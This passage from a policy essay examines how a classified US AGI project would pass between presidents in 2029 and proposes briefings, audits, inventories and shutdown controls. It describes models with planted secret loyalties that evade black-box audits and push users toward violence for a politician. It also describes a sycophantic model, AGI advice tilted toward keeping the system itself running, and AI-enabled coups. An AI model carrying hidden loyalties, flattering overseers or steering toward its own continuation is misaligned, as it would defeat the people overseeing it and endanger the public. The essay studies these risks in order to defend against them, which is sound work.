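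A secret project would address that danger by keeping the model from the public. It would not spread the responsibility Gibbons worries about, because the main decisions would move from several competing chief executives to one president. The president is at least elected, and Congress can cut the project's funding. But classification would end much of the ordinary scrutiny companies now face from customers, outside researchers and rivals.

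Another objection is that other countries might retaliate. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would probably try to stop an American attempt to gain a permanent advantage. It could steal the models or sabotage the data centers, and a large project would be hard to conceal. Supporters can answer that China is already spying on the companies and that a government project would at least be better defended. That addresses theft, but it does little to address the risk that a rival attacks because it fears losing the race.

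Much of the disagreement depends on how decisive people expect AGI to be. If the first country to build it would gain overwhelming military power, leaving it to poorly guarded companies looks reckless, but so does provoking a rival that believes the same thing. If the benefits arrive gradually and other countries soon catch up, buying models from several competing suppliers is cheaper and sacrifices little. Better security at the companies is worthwhile in both cases, and the June 2026 memorandum already offers them government help, including staff vetting and protection for data centers.

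The proposals cover changes in the project's political leadership in less detail. Trump cannot be elected again, so a different president is due to take office on 20 January 2029. If Aschenbrenner's dates are right and the project begins in 2027 or 2028, it would pass to that president within about two years, possibly before it had produced anything its founders would call AGI.

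## How handing over a classified AGI project would differ

If a classified AGI project existed by the 2028 election, much of the handover would look familiar. Few officials would know the details, most of the president-elect's briefers would work for the project, and its sites and contracts would be in place before 20 January. Truman and Kennedy both dealt with problems of this kind. But an AGI system would also have features that no earlier secret program had:

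| | Nuclear weapons | Classified AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Change during a transition | A settled design stays the same for months | The system may improve noticeably |
| Use in domestic politics | Almost none | Campaign advice, propaganda, surveillance and legal strategy |
| People who have to cooperate | Crews, guards and officers at each step | Perhaps very few, once AI does most of the staff's work |
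| Copies | Inspectors can count the weapons | Anyone with access can copy the weights and leave the original in place |
| Advice to the president | Comes from people | Comes from people and from the system itself |

### How far could a system advance in 74 days?

The 2028 election falls on 7 November, 74 days before the inauguration. If a measure of AI capability doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(74/*d*) during the transition. By 30 April 2029, when the new president has been in office for a hundred days, it has grown by a factor of 2^(174/*d*) since the election.

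METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon, and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needed. The time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures how difficult a task the model can complete, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

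METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several doubling times, depending on the starting year. The last row of this table is an assumption.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth by 20 January | Growth by 30 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 1.8 times | 3.9 times |
| 60 days | Assumed further acceleration | 2.4 times | 7.5 times |

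The 131-day figure is the most defensible, because it covers recent models and METR gives a margin of error for it, from 107 to 161 days. The 89-day figure covers fewer models and comes without one, but a president-elect should still take the faster rate seriously. If the project's system could handle a 40-hour task, about a week's work, on election day, and its horizon doubled every 89 days, it could handle nearly two weeks' work by the inauguration and nearly four by the end of April.

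There is also some reason to consider a doubling time of 60 days. In 2026, a METR team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team found the company's models improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Doubling the pace of the 131-day trend would give a doubling time of about 65 days. However, the team used a different measure from the one behind that trend, and its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

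The effect on researchers may be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labor. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labor, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast.
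3. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calls the last figure very uncertain. If faster research keeps producing better AI researchers, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On that assumption, a project could change radically between one president's last budget and the next president's first.

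### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check, while most government work depends on knowing the background and dealing with other people. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons to differ enormously between fields. Success half the time is also too low a standard for most things a president would order. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which includes the 40-hour example.

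In November 2026 METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and this kind of judgment matters more to a president than programming does.

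A tenfold increase in time horizon can also mean different things at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every set of assumptions tested, though a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Officials could therefore be more confident in predicting how fast the time horizon will grow than in judging what a system can do on a given day.

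A president-elect's briefings on an AGI project would go out of date quickly. In April 1945, Groves could tell Truman roughly what would be ready in August because the bomb designs were settled. An AGI project's director who briefed a president-elect in mid-November would describe a weaker system than the one the new president took over in January, and might not know which abilities it would gain by then.

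Getting a second opinion in time would also be hard. METR's team spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), three days longer than the whole transition, and interviewed about 15 employees. The report says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A president-elect's advisers would probably have less time than METR had, and secrecy rules could restrict them more.

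### A campaign adviser for one side

Nuclear weapons are almost useless in an election, because a president could not win votes by threatening to bomb American cities. An AGI system could help a president win by writing speeches, finding weaknesses in an opponent's record and planning legal challenges to the result, while continuing to do ordinary government work.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In one of its two endings, "slowdown," an oversight committee of officials and company leaders controls the most advanced system while the sitting vice president runs for president in 2028. Officials already ask the system how the public will react to policies. The committee debates whether the system may also help with campaign strategy, and whether the opposition candidate should have equal access. Some members threaten to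 expose any misuse, the committee gives both candidates access, and the vice president wins.

A president can properly ask how voters would react to a draft law, but the answer is just as useful to a campaign, which made the imaginary committee's task difficult. The Hatch Act, which limits political activity by federal employees, exempts the president and vice president.

Equal access in the last months of the campaign would not make the contest equal, because the incumbent would have had years of practice with the system. It would also be a much bigger concession than the briefings nominees now receive. In 2016 briefers could offer one nominee a briefing on any subject the other had asked about. Letting a candidate use the government's most secret system would give its abilities to someone who might lose the election. The candidate would also take a risk, since anyone who could read the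 system's logs would learn the campaign's plans.

In the scenario, the president's party wins the election, so the hardest case doesn't arise. If the opposition had won, the losing side would have controlled the system for another 74 days.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from the team behind *AI 2027*, recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI research so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. The team puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, thinks that without such a deal there is about an even chance that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2028, three weeks before the next president takes office. He also thinks superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons in domestic politics, because a president could not use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of the United States, whereas superintelligence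 would be as effective in a political struggle as in everything else.

### Who would the system obey?

At noon on 20 January 2029, soldiers and civil servants will start working for a new president. They will know this from the news, the ceremony and the law. An AI system will start obeying the new president only if its developers trained it to obey whoever holds the office and it correctly identifies who that is.

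*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. The systems it considers are far more capable than the models of early 2025 and surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Until now, every ruler has depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to join a coup, and officials can resign, as the attorney general did in 1973 when Nixon ordered him to fire the prosecutor investigating the White House. A leader whose soldiers and officials are AI systems may not need anyone's agreement.

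Some systems might openly put one leader's orders first. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who presses the military to deploy robot soldiers quickly during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which comes first. After a disputed election, such robots might keep obeying a defeated president who claimed to have won. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems usually have less context than people and are easier to fool, for example with false reports of recent events. It is also hard to write rules in advance for a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal.

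A legitimate election winner could abuse the same systems. If the outgoing president had replaced much of the civil service with obedient AI but used it with restraint, the new president would inherit that AI and might use it with less restraint. Even a smooth handover could therefore be dangerous if nothing limited what the new president could order the AI to do.

A secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group, would be harder to detect. Davidson and colleagues distinguish it from a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in response to a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal system would appear to work for the institution while flexibly advancing the interests of that person or group. Conspirators might have to corrupt only one generation of systems, because those systems could help build the next and pass the loyalty on.

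Davidson and colleagues consider the head of an AI project the most likely person to do this. If the government largely controlled the project, a senior official could be in the same position. An outgoing administration could then hand over every password and file while the system continued to work for its old leaders. The new president would have full legal authority and might not notice that anything was wrong.

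Doing this to a prominent model without anyone noticing would have been very difficult in April 2025. Researchers had trained models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and the work involved many people. Detection methods should also improve. But auditors may have weaker AI than the project they are checking, or no access to its training data, and both problems are more likely inside a classified compartment.

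Even if the system had no secret loyalty, a new president who could not rule one out might ask trusted staff to retrain it, which would give those staff an opportunity to insert a loyalty of their own.

Without tampering with the systems, officials could cite security and restrict the best ones to a few people, using compartments designed to limit access. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. An incumbent with even a small share of that capacity could search the rules on counting electoral votes for loopholes, or prepare a legal case for delaying the inauguration, while the president-elect might have only a handful of cleared aides to respond.

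An outgoing president might seize power without wanting a dictatorship. One motive that Davidson and colleagues mention is a belief that *not* seizing power would lead to catastrophe. The people running such a powerful project could easily come to believe this if they distrusted the successor, and their distrust might sometimes be justified.

### Copies and self-interested advice

Checking an inventory can reveal a missing warhead but not an unauthorized copy of model weights, because copying the file leaves the original in place. The CIA's forbidden toxin took more than five years to turn up in a storeroom, and a stray copy of the weights could fit on a few drives in a desk. A former official would need many specialized chips to use the copy on a large scale, but a small group could run it on rented computers, perhaps after further training to remove its restrictions.

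Copying also has advantages for a successor. The government could give the president-elect's experts an identical system to test, which was impossible with the 82-ton Mike device. A new president could also stop the project and store the weights in case a later president wanted to resume it. Carter kept the option of reviving the B-1 by paying to maintain aircraft and engineers, but storing a file would cost far less. But a president who gave up AGI, as Nixon gave up germ weapons, would find it very hard to convince a rival that no copies remained.

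The new president might also ask the system itself whether to continue the project. Kennedy's main briefing paper on Cuba came from Bissell, who was running the operation, but Kennedy could at least see that Bissell had a stake in it. An AGI system could read every file, answer at any hour and explain technical points patiently, and many new presidents would probably prefer it to a hurried briefing from departing officials.

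The AGI's answers to a new president could be biased. The people who trained it might have unintentionally passed on their own enthusiasm, or it might favor plans that kept it running. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, an early model often tells researchers what they want to hear, and the company's safety team wonders whether it is really honest or has learned to be honest only about things that testers can check. An AGI might also tell a president what they want to hear, assuring one determined to beat China that the race was winnable, or one worried about safety that the risks were manageable.

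### What would still restrain a president?

Many of these dangers depend on AI that can operate without people, which may not exist by 2029. A president who refused to leave would still need data centers, electricity, replacement chips and engineers to keep the machines running. Private companies own most of the facilities, and their employees could refuse to help. This dependence on other people is probably the best protection for a handover in the next few years. It will weaken as companies and armies automate, and Davidson and colleagues expect competition to push both to do so.

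Rival developers would provide another check, because a president-elect could use one company's system to examine advice from the government's system. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is significantly higher if there is only one leading project, though having several would not remove it. How well a rival's system could check the government's depends a lot on how far behind it is. *AI 2027* puts its fictional competitors three to nine months behind the leader. On inauguration day, a competitor three months behind would have roughly what the leader had in late October, before the election. If the national project absorbed the leading companies, the president-elect might have no independent system to consult.

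The law would also favor the new president. The Constitution ends the old term at noon even if the outgoing administration hasn't handed over access to the project, and courts and Congress can act against officials who resist. But courts and Congress are slow, and they can act only if they know about the resistance. The Washington appeals court ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic almost seven months after Hegseth made it. A measure that doubled every 89 days would have grown about fivefold in that time.

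Skeptics can also argue that AI will advance too slowly for any of this to matter by 2029. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. Estimates based on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete with 80 percent reliability were 33 times too long for work at OpenAI and 41 times too long for work at Google. The forecasts in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks.

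Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read the time horizon as a description of what AI can do in an office, but the gap could still close soon. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI's performance in real work also doubled every 131 days, it would close the gap in about 22 months. Naam reports that progress inside OpenAI was much slower than the forecasts between June and October 2026. If that continued, closing the gap would take longer. A slower project would resemble an ordinary weapons program and might span several presidencies before it produced AGI.

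### Would private control avoid the problem?

Opponents of a national project can argue that the handover problem is a reason to leave AGI to companies. Company executives don't leave on 20 January, and their work continued through the 2025 inauguration. A president who didn't control the most powerful systems couldn't keep them from a successor, and the successor wouldn't inherit the means to abuse them. A company with customers in both parties would also have a commercial reason to treat both fairly.

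But a chief executive has no fixed term, faces no election and has no legal duty to brief a successor. Davidson and colleagues also worry most about executives as a source of secret loyalties, since they could direct AI staff to build these in without any employee finding out. Companies have leadership crises too, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within a week.

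The president would still have a role if private companies controlled AGI. The government already uses the companies' models on classified networks, so each new president inherits some dependence on those models and can press the companies through contracts and orders, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

The strongest argument for private control is that there are several companies. But if one company gained a long lead, its chief executive could hold as much power as a president with a secret project, and voters could not remove that person after four years. A government project that left strong competitors outside it would at least give a new president someone outside the project to consult.

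## Steps for handing over a classified AGI project

Two published designs cover much of what a safer national AGI project would need. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board that can refuse dangerous steps, regular safety reports and plans for emergencies. Davidson and colleagues propose rules to keep a small group from using the system to seize power. Both focus on running a project, so a handover procedure has to combine their ideas with inferences from earlier changes of president.

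| Stage | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the election | Tell people outside the president's circle | Published for Congress; inferred for the vice president and nominees |
| Before the election | Ban partisan use and keep logs | Published |
| Transition | Brief the president-elect on development programs | Inferred from 1945 |
| Transition | Clear advisers whom the president-elect chooses | Inferred from 1961, 1977 and 2008 |
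| Transition | Hold back irreversible steps | Published checkpoints; the hold is inferred from 1952 |
| Inauguration | List everything and change the keys | Partly published; the full inventory is inferred from the CIA's toxin |
| Inauguration | Audit for secret loyalties | Published |
| First hundred days | Review the project by a fixed date | Inferred from 1961 and 1977 |
| Throughout | Keep safeguards that no president can remove alone | Published |

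Congress would have to create the last of these, and the duty to brief, well before the 2028 election.

### Who should know before the election

The vice president should hear about the project on taking office and get regular updates, because a president can die at any time. Davidson and colleagues also want several legislators from every major party to know what such a project can do. Under the existing rules for waived Pentagon programs, a few committee leaders would learn of the project, but they would need technical staff with security clearances to understand it.

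Deciding what to tell the nominees is harder. If they are told nothing, they may make campaign promises that conflict with the project, but a full briefing could give a challenger material to attack the incumbent, as Nixon believed happened in 1960. A reasonable compromise is to tell both nominees after the conventions that the project exists and who runs it, and to let each name advisers to receive security clearances.

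Officials can easily fail to tell the vice president about the project because each assumes that another has done so. With a signed and dated record of every briefing, they could see who had been left out before, for example, a committee leader first learned of the project from a newspaper.

### Keeping the system out of the campaign

Davidson and colleagues propose that government AI should serve official purposes and never a party's or a politician's private interests. They would also share AI's strategic abilities with the public where possible, so that nobody has an exclusive advantage. If that is too dangerous, they would give trusted outsiders, including people from several parties, the same access as the head of state.

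Banning campaign use of the system is more practical than lending it to both campaigns, which would be risky, or offering it to the public, which a secret project cannot do. The system could still answer a president's questions about public opinion, since it would be a poor adviser if it refused them all, and log the exchanges for reviewers from both parties to read.

Davidson and colleagues point out that reviewing logs after the fact works best against abuses that take many requests. Running an election campaign with the AGI would take thousands. Reviewers who do not work for the White House should look for a surge of polling questions in September, requests with no official task behind them, and gaps in the log.

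### Briefing the president-elect

Transition summaries under the 2004 law can leave out a weapon that is still in development. Congress could prevent this by amending the law to explicitly include research and development programs, set a deadline of ten days after the election result is clear, and require the project's director and an inspector general to sign the summary. An executive order would be quicker, but the president who issued it could revoke it the day after losing the election.

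Either rule could be ignored. The Center for Presidential Transition (2025) concludes from the 2024–25 transition that compliance with the legal steps "cannot be assumed", and suggests that the incoming team may have distrusted the outgoing administration. Committee leaders of both parties should therefore hold a sealed copy, so that a president-elect who has refused every meeting could still read it on taking office at noon on 20 January.

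The briefing should explain what the system can do now, what the project expects it to be able to do by the inauguration, and how much of the project AI already runs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides AI's role into doing the research, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. It reports that AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The director of a similar national project could therefore unknowingly give an inaccurate briefing about what its AI was doing.

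For that reason, the president-elect should also hear from researchers without their managers in the room. In their report on a national project, Harris and Harris recommend constant direct contact between overseers and technical staff, after dozens of people complained to them that AI companies' policy teams filter what the government hears. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent process modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel hears each case and a stand-in can speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous. The briefing should include a list of unresolved dissents, since Szilard's petition never reached Truman.

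The project should update the briefing every two weeks, because the system may improve noticeably during the transition. The new president's staff can later check whether the briefings were complete by comparing them with the project's files and noting any important fact that project staff knew at the time but left out.

### Advisers who can test the system

In January 2025 the *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), urged "moonshot" programs to develop AGI, modeled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project. Anyone could offer such advice while the United States had no explicitly named national AGI program, as SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) reported. If a secret project existed, only people with access to it could give useful advice.

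The project could lend the president-elect its own experts, who would need no new clearances but would have a stake in keeping it going. The president-elect could choose anyone instead, but the background checks might take months. A better option would be to clear perhaps twenty specialists before each election and let each presidential nominee pick four or five. The outgoing administration could object in writing to an individual on security grounds, but could not exclude a whole category of adviser as Bush did in 2008.

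Finding suitable people is difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing on the government's AI testing center, independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and people who test new defense technology. A candidate's machine learning publications are a poor guide, because most of the 111 AI experts in one survey had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

The advisers should get an identical copy of the system in a secure room and design their own tests. If by mid-December they have seen only demonstrations, or still lack access to the compartment, the president-elect does not yet have independent advice.

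### What should wait until 20 January

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's board to approve a model at several checkpoints, including before its main training, before the project uses it internally and before it gains access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough. The Mike test suggests adding stricter limits after an election, but those limits should depend on how much harm a delay would do.

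| Step | Could the successor undo it? | Cost of waiting 74 days | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting weights, training data or logs | No | Almost none | Forbid it |
| Changing the model specification | The text, yes; its influence on later models, perhaps not | Small | Wait, except for urgent safety fixes |
| Putting the system into weapons or military command | With difficulty, once forces depend on it | Large if an attack is likely | Wait, unless there is an immediate military need |
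| Giving the system wider permissions | Usually, if the records are complete | Usually small | Allow it, but make the permission expire soon after the inauguration |
| Starting a major training run | It can be stopped, but the money is gone and the new model may be stolen | Up to 74 days of progress | Require the board's approval and notice to the president-elect |

The training run is the hardest case. If all progress stopped for 74 days, the project would lose about four-fifths of a three-month lead over a rival, but only about a quarter of a nine-month lead. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* makes the general point that a larger lead leaves more room to pause. A narrower hold uses up less of the lead, because researchers can keep running small experiments and finish training they began before the election.

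The people who want to start the run should not also estimate the rival's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate intelligence office for this, since a project's builders have reason to exaggerate the competition. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to work less cautiously.

An outgoing president who sees an immediate danger should be able to override the hold, but should have to send written reasons to the president-elect and committee leaders within a day. Nobody should treat the president-elect's silence as consent, as Bissell and Dulles mistakenly did with Kennedy.

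Staff can also evade a hold by starting a huge run in late October or by describing a major change as routine maintenance. Auditors can catch some of this by comparing the electricity and chips in use with the work the board has approved.

### The inventory and the keys

By the morning of the inauguration, the new president's advisers should have a list of:

- every version of the weights, and every authorized copy
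- the computing sites, including those that contractors own
- the accounts and access keys of people and AI agents
- every permission that lets the system act without asking

Davidson and colleagues propose taking a digital fingerprint of the model's weights as soon as training ends and storing it in several safe places. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole file, and changing even one number in the file changes the code. The new team can compute it again to check whether anyone has altered the weights since. But a matching fingerprint does not rule out tampering during training or the existence of other copies. To look for other copies, inspectors need access logs, records of large data transfers and permission to search storerooms.

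AI agents need the same attention as staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that government should adapt its continuous monitoring of employees to AI models in high-stakes work. Each agent could have a named official responsible for it, and any agent without one should lose its access. Eisenhower's instructions to nuclear commanders stayed in force under later presidents, so permissions for the AI system should expire unless the new president renews them. Defensive systems would need a grace period of a few weeks so the country isn't left exposed on the first day.

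Former officials' access should end at noon. Changing all the other keys at the same moment would be risky, because one mistake could lock out the engineers who keep the system safe. The project can replace those keys over several days, with two people present for each change, one of them from the new administration. As with the coded locks on nuclear weapons, control depends on who holds the new codes. AI needs a further check, because a nuclear crew has few choices to make, while a user can ask an AI system for almost anything. Harris and Harris therefore suggest a way to validate the instructions themselves. They also suggest that nobody should talk alone to a highly persuasive system.

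The new president should then test the shutdown controls. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting the president halt training at any time, but the order would go through a designated person on site, because the computers would have no outside connection and couldn't be shut down remotely. A drill in the first week would show whether that person answers and whether the computers stop. The State Department already holds exercises that aim to deliver urgent warnings in under ten minutes.

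### Auditing for secret loyalties

The agencies best placed to audit a government model belong to the executive branch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that these agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but little reason to look for loyalty to the executive itself. The paper proposes an evaluator under Congress, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office. After a change of party, the new president would be eager to find any loyalty to the previous president, but the evaluator would still be needed to check that nobody had added a new loyalty.

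*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a real example of this concern, a model already in public use that consulted one particular person's views before answering some political questions. That behavior was fairly easy to spot, but a deliberate loyalty could be much harder to find.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an open model to favor a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that might help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it behaved normally. The trained behavior appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it.

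They then tried five ways of questioning the models. An auditor who knew only that a model might be secretly loyal did not detect the loyalty, and neither did one who also knew what triggered the behavior. When the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of attempts.

That result is more encouraging for a handover than it first appears. A new administration would have obvious names to try, such as the outgoing president and the project's director. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, thirty attempts would have about a 96 percent chance of exposing the loyalty. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into much more ordinary training data, the success rate for direct questions fell to 3 percent or zero. An expert insider could probably hide a loyalty even better.

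Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though with more false alarms. This is a strong reason to forbid an outgoing administration from deleting that data. Davidson and colleagues would also give auditors the training code and its full change history.

But more access does not guarantee success. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models with planted behaviors. The investigator did best with tools limited to questioning the model, and its success varied greatly with how the behavior had been trained in. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that developers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

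An audit that finds no hidden loyalty is therefore weak evidence unless the auditors have shown that they can find one. To test them, the evaluator could secretly plant loyalties in some copies of the system and mix those copies with untouched ones. If the auditors catch only two of ten altered copies, the new president should not put much trust in a clean result on the real system. The audit should begin in November, on the advisers' copy, because it may take longer than the transition.

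If the audit is inconclusive, the president could return to an older model with complete records, or keep the current one away from weapons, elections and the training of its successors. If the president retrains the system instead, auditors should supervise the new administration's staff as well.

### A review with a deadline

By 30 April 2029, a hundred days after the inauguration, the new president should decide in writing whether to continue, change or stop the project. If the president has not decided by then, no new training run should start. A contract deadline forced Carter to decide on the B-1 bomber, whereas nobody formally reconsidered in early 1961 whether to overthrow Castro by force.

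Waiting a hundred days to review the project is a compromise. A president who reviews it in the first week will depend on the people who run it, and one who waits a year may find that it has grown too important to stop. Work could continue during the review, within limits the outgoing board had already approved.

The review needs advisers who disagree. Harris and Harris think the United States must prepare to build superintelligence before China does, though they accept that it may be impossible to control. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favor building the means for an international halt and then carrying out the halt. They rate a US national project as low-risk for misuse by outsiders, but high-risk for war, loss of control and permanent authoritarian rule. They also ask how such a project would recognize that its strategy had become too dangerous. One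 answer is to write down the warning signs before anyone has an interest in explaining them away.

Besides continuing or stopping the project, a new president could move some of the secret work into a broad national program like Apollo. An article in Lawfare argues for that kind of program instead of a narrow one like the Manhattan Project. The president should send the review back if everyone who drafted it works for the project, or if every option in it involves continuing at full speed.

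### Safeguards that outlast a president

Hastings-Woodhouse models the proposed board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them. The existing board can only make recommendations, but Congress would give the new board the power to refuse. The most consequential decisions would need a supermajority. If that meant four votes out of five, no party could approve a dangerous step alone.

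Stopping a training run should be much easier than starting one. Under the same proposal, even a junior researcher could halt a run briefly, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A saboteur could exploit this, but could halt a run for only an hour or so without a senior person's approval.

Other safeguards would spread control more widely. Davidson and colleagues want the military to buy AI from several suppliers, and warn that this achieves little if the suppliers all build on one model. They prefer a partnership with companies to nationalization, and suggest that Congress might have to approve hiring and removing the project's leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a special inspector general with technical expertise, like the one Congress created to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

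A determined president could still weaken all this, as Davidson and colleagues admit. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers perhaps the closest model for the new board's powers. A president could also leave seats empty. The law should therefore bar high-risk steps while the board has fewer than four members, so that a president gains nothing by emptying it. Long vacancies or a board that never refused anything would be warning signs.

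### Leaks and vetoes

The most immediate objection is that informing more people will cause leaks. This procedure might add fifty people to the thousands of employees who already know the secret, but some of the fifty would be politicians with a motive to talk. Harris and Harris note that a project has to balance checks on its leaders against keeping major decisions secret. However, everyone they consulted agreed that rivals would notice the project's energy use. The weights and technical methods need the most protection, and nominees and most legislators don't need access to them.

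It is more troubling that an unelected board could block an elected president. Voters might choose a president to speed the project up, and two board members could prevent the president from doing so. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to limit the board to technical safety, but concedes there is no clear line between safety and strategy, since fear of a rival affects how much risk people will accept.

The board's veto is easier to defend if it applies only to a few steps that could cause irreversible harm. The president could still stop the project, negotiate with rivals and ask Congress to change the law. Congress could also let the president override the veto for thirty days in an emergency, with written reasons. That would weaken the safeguard, since irreversible harm could happen within thirty days, but a president facing a real attack would probably ignore a rule with no exceptions.

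### A change of party in January 2029

Suppose a classified project exists and both nominees learn of it in August 2028. The challenger picks four advisers from the cleared group, then wins the election on 7 November.

The full briefing takes place on 17 November. The director expects the system to be able to run most of the project's research by spring. A researcher, speaking without managers present, says people have stopped reading most of the monitors' warnings. The advisers get their copy of the system a week later.

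On 5 December the outgoing president asks to start a major training run, because the intelligence office thinks China is four months behind. The president-elect offers no opinion. The board votes three to two in favor, but approval requires four votes, so the run is delayed while smaller experiments continue.

By mid-January the auditors have found eight of the ten loyalties planted to test them, and none in the real system. But three weeks of training data from September are missing, and nobody can disprove the director's claim that a storage fault is to blame.

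At noon on 20 January the project closes the accounts of 41 departing officials. The fingerprints match at two computing sites but not at the third, where engineers installed an update on 15 January under an old permission and forgot to record it. The new president orders that site to stop. The order takes 50 minutes to carry out because the designated person is on a plane and the deputy wants to check that the call is genuine.

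On 30 April the president decides to continue the project but retrain the system from the August version, the last one with complete records. The new president's own staff may not touch the training data without an auditor present. Retraining will take about ten weeks, and the intelligence office expects China to close more than half the gap in that time.
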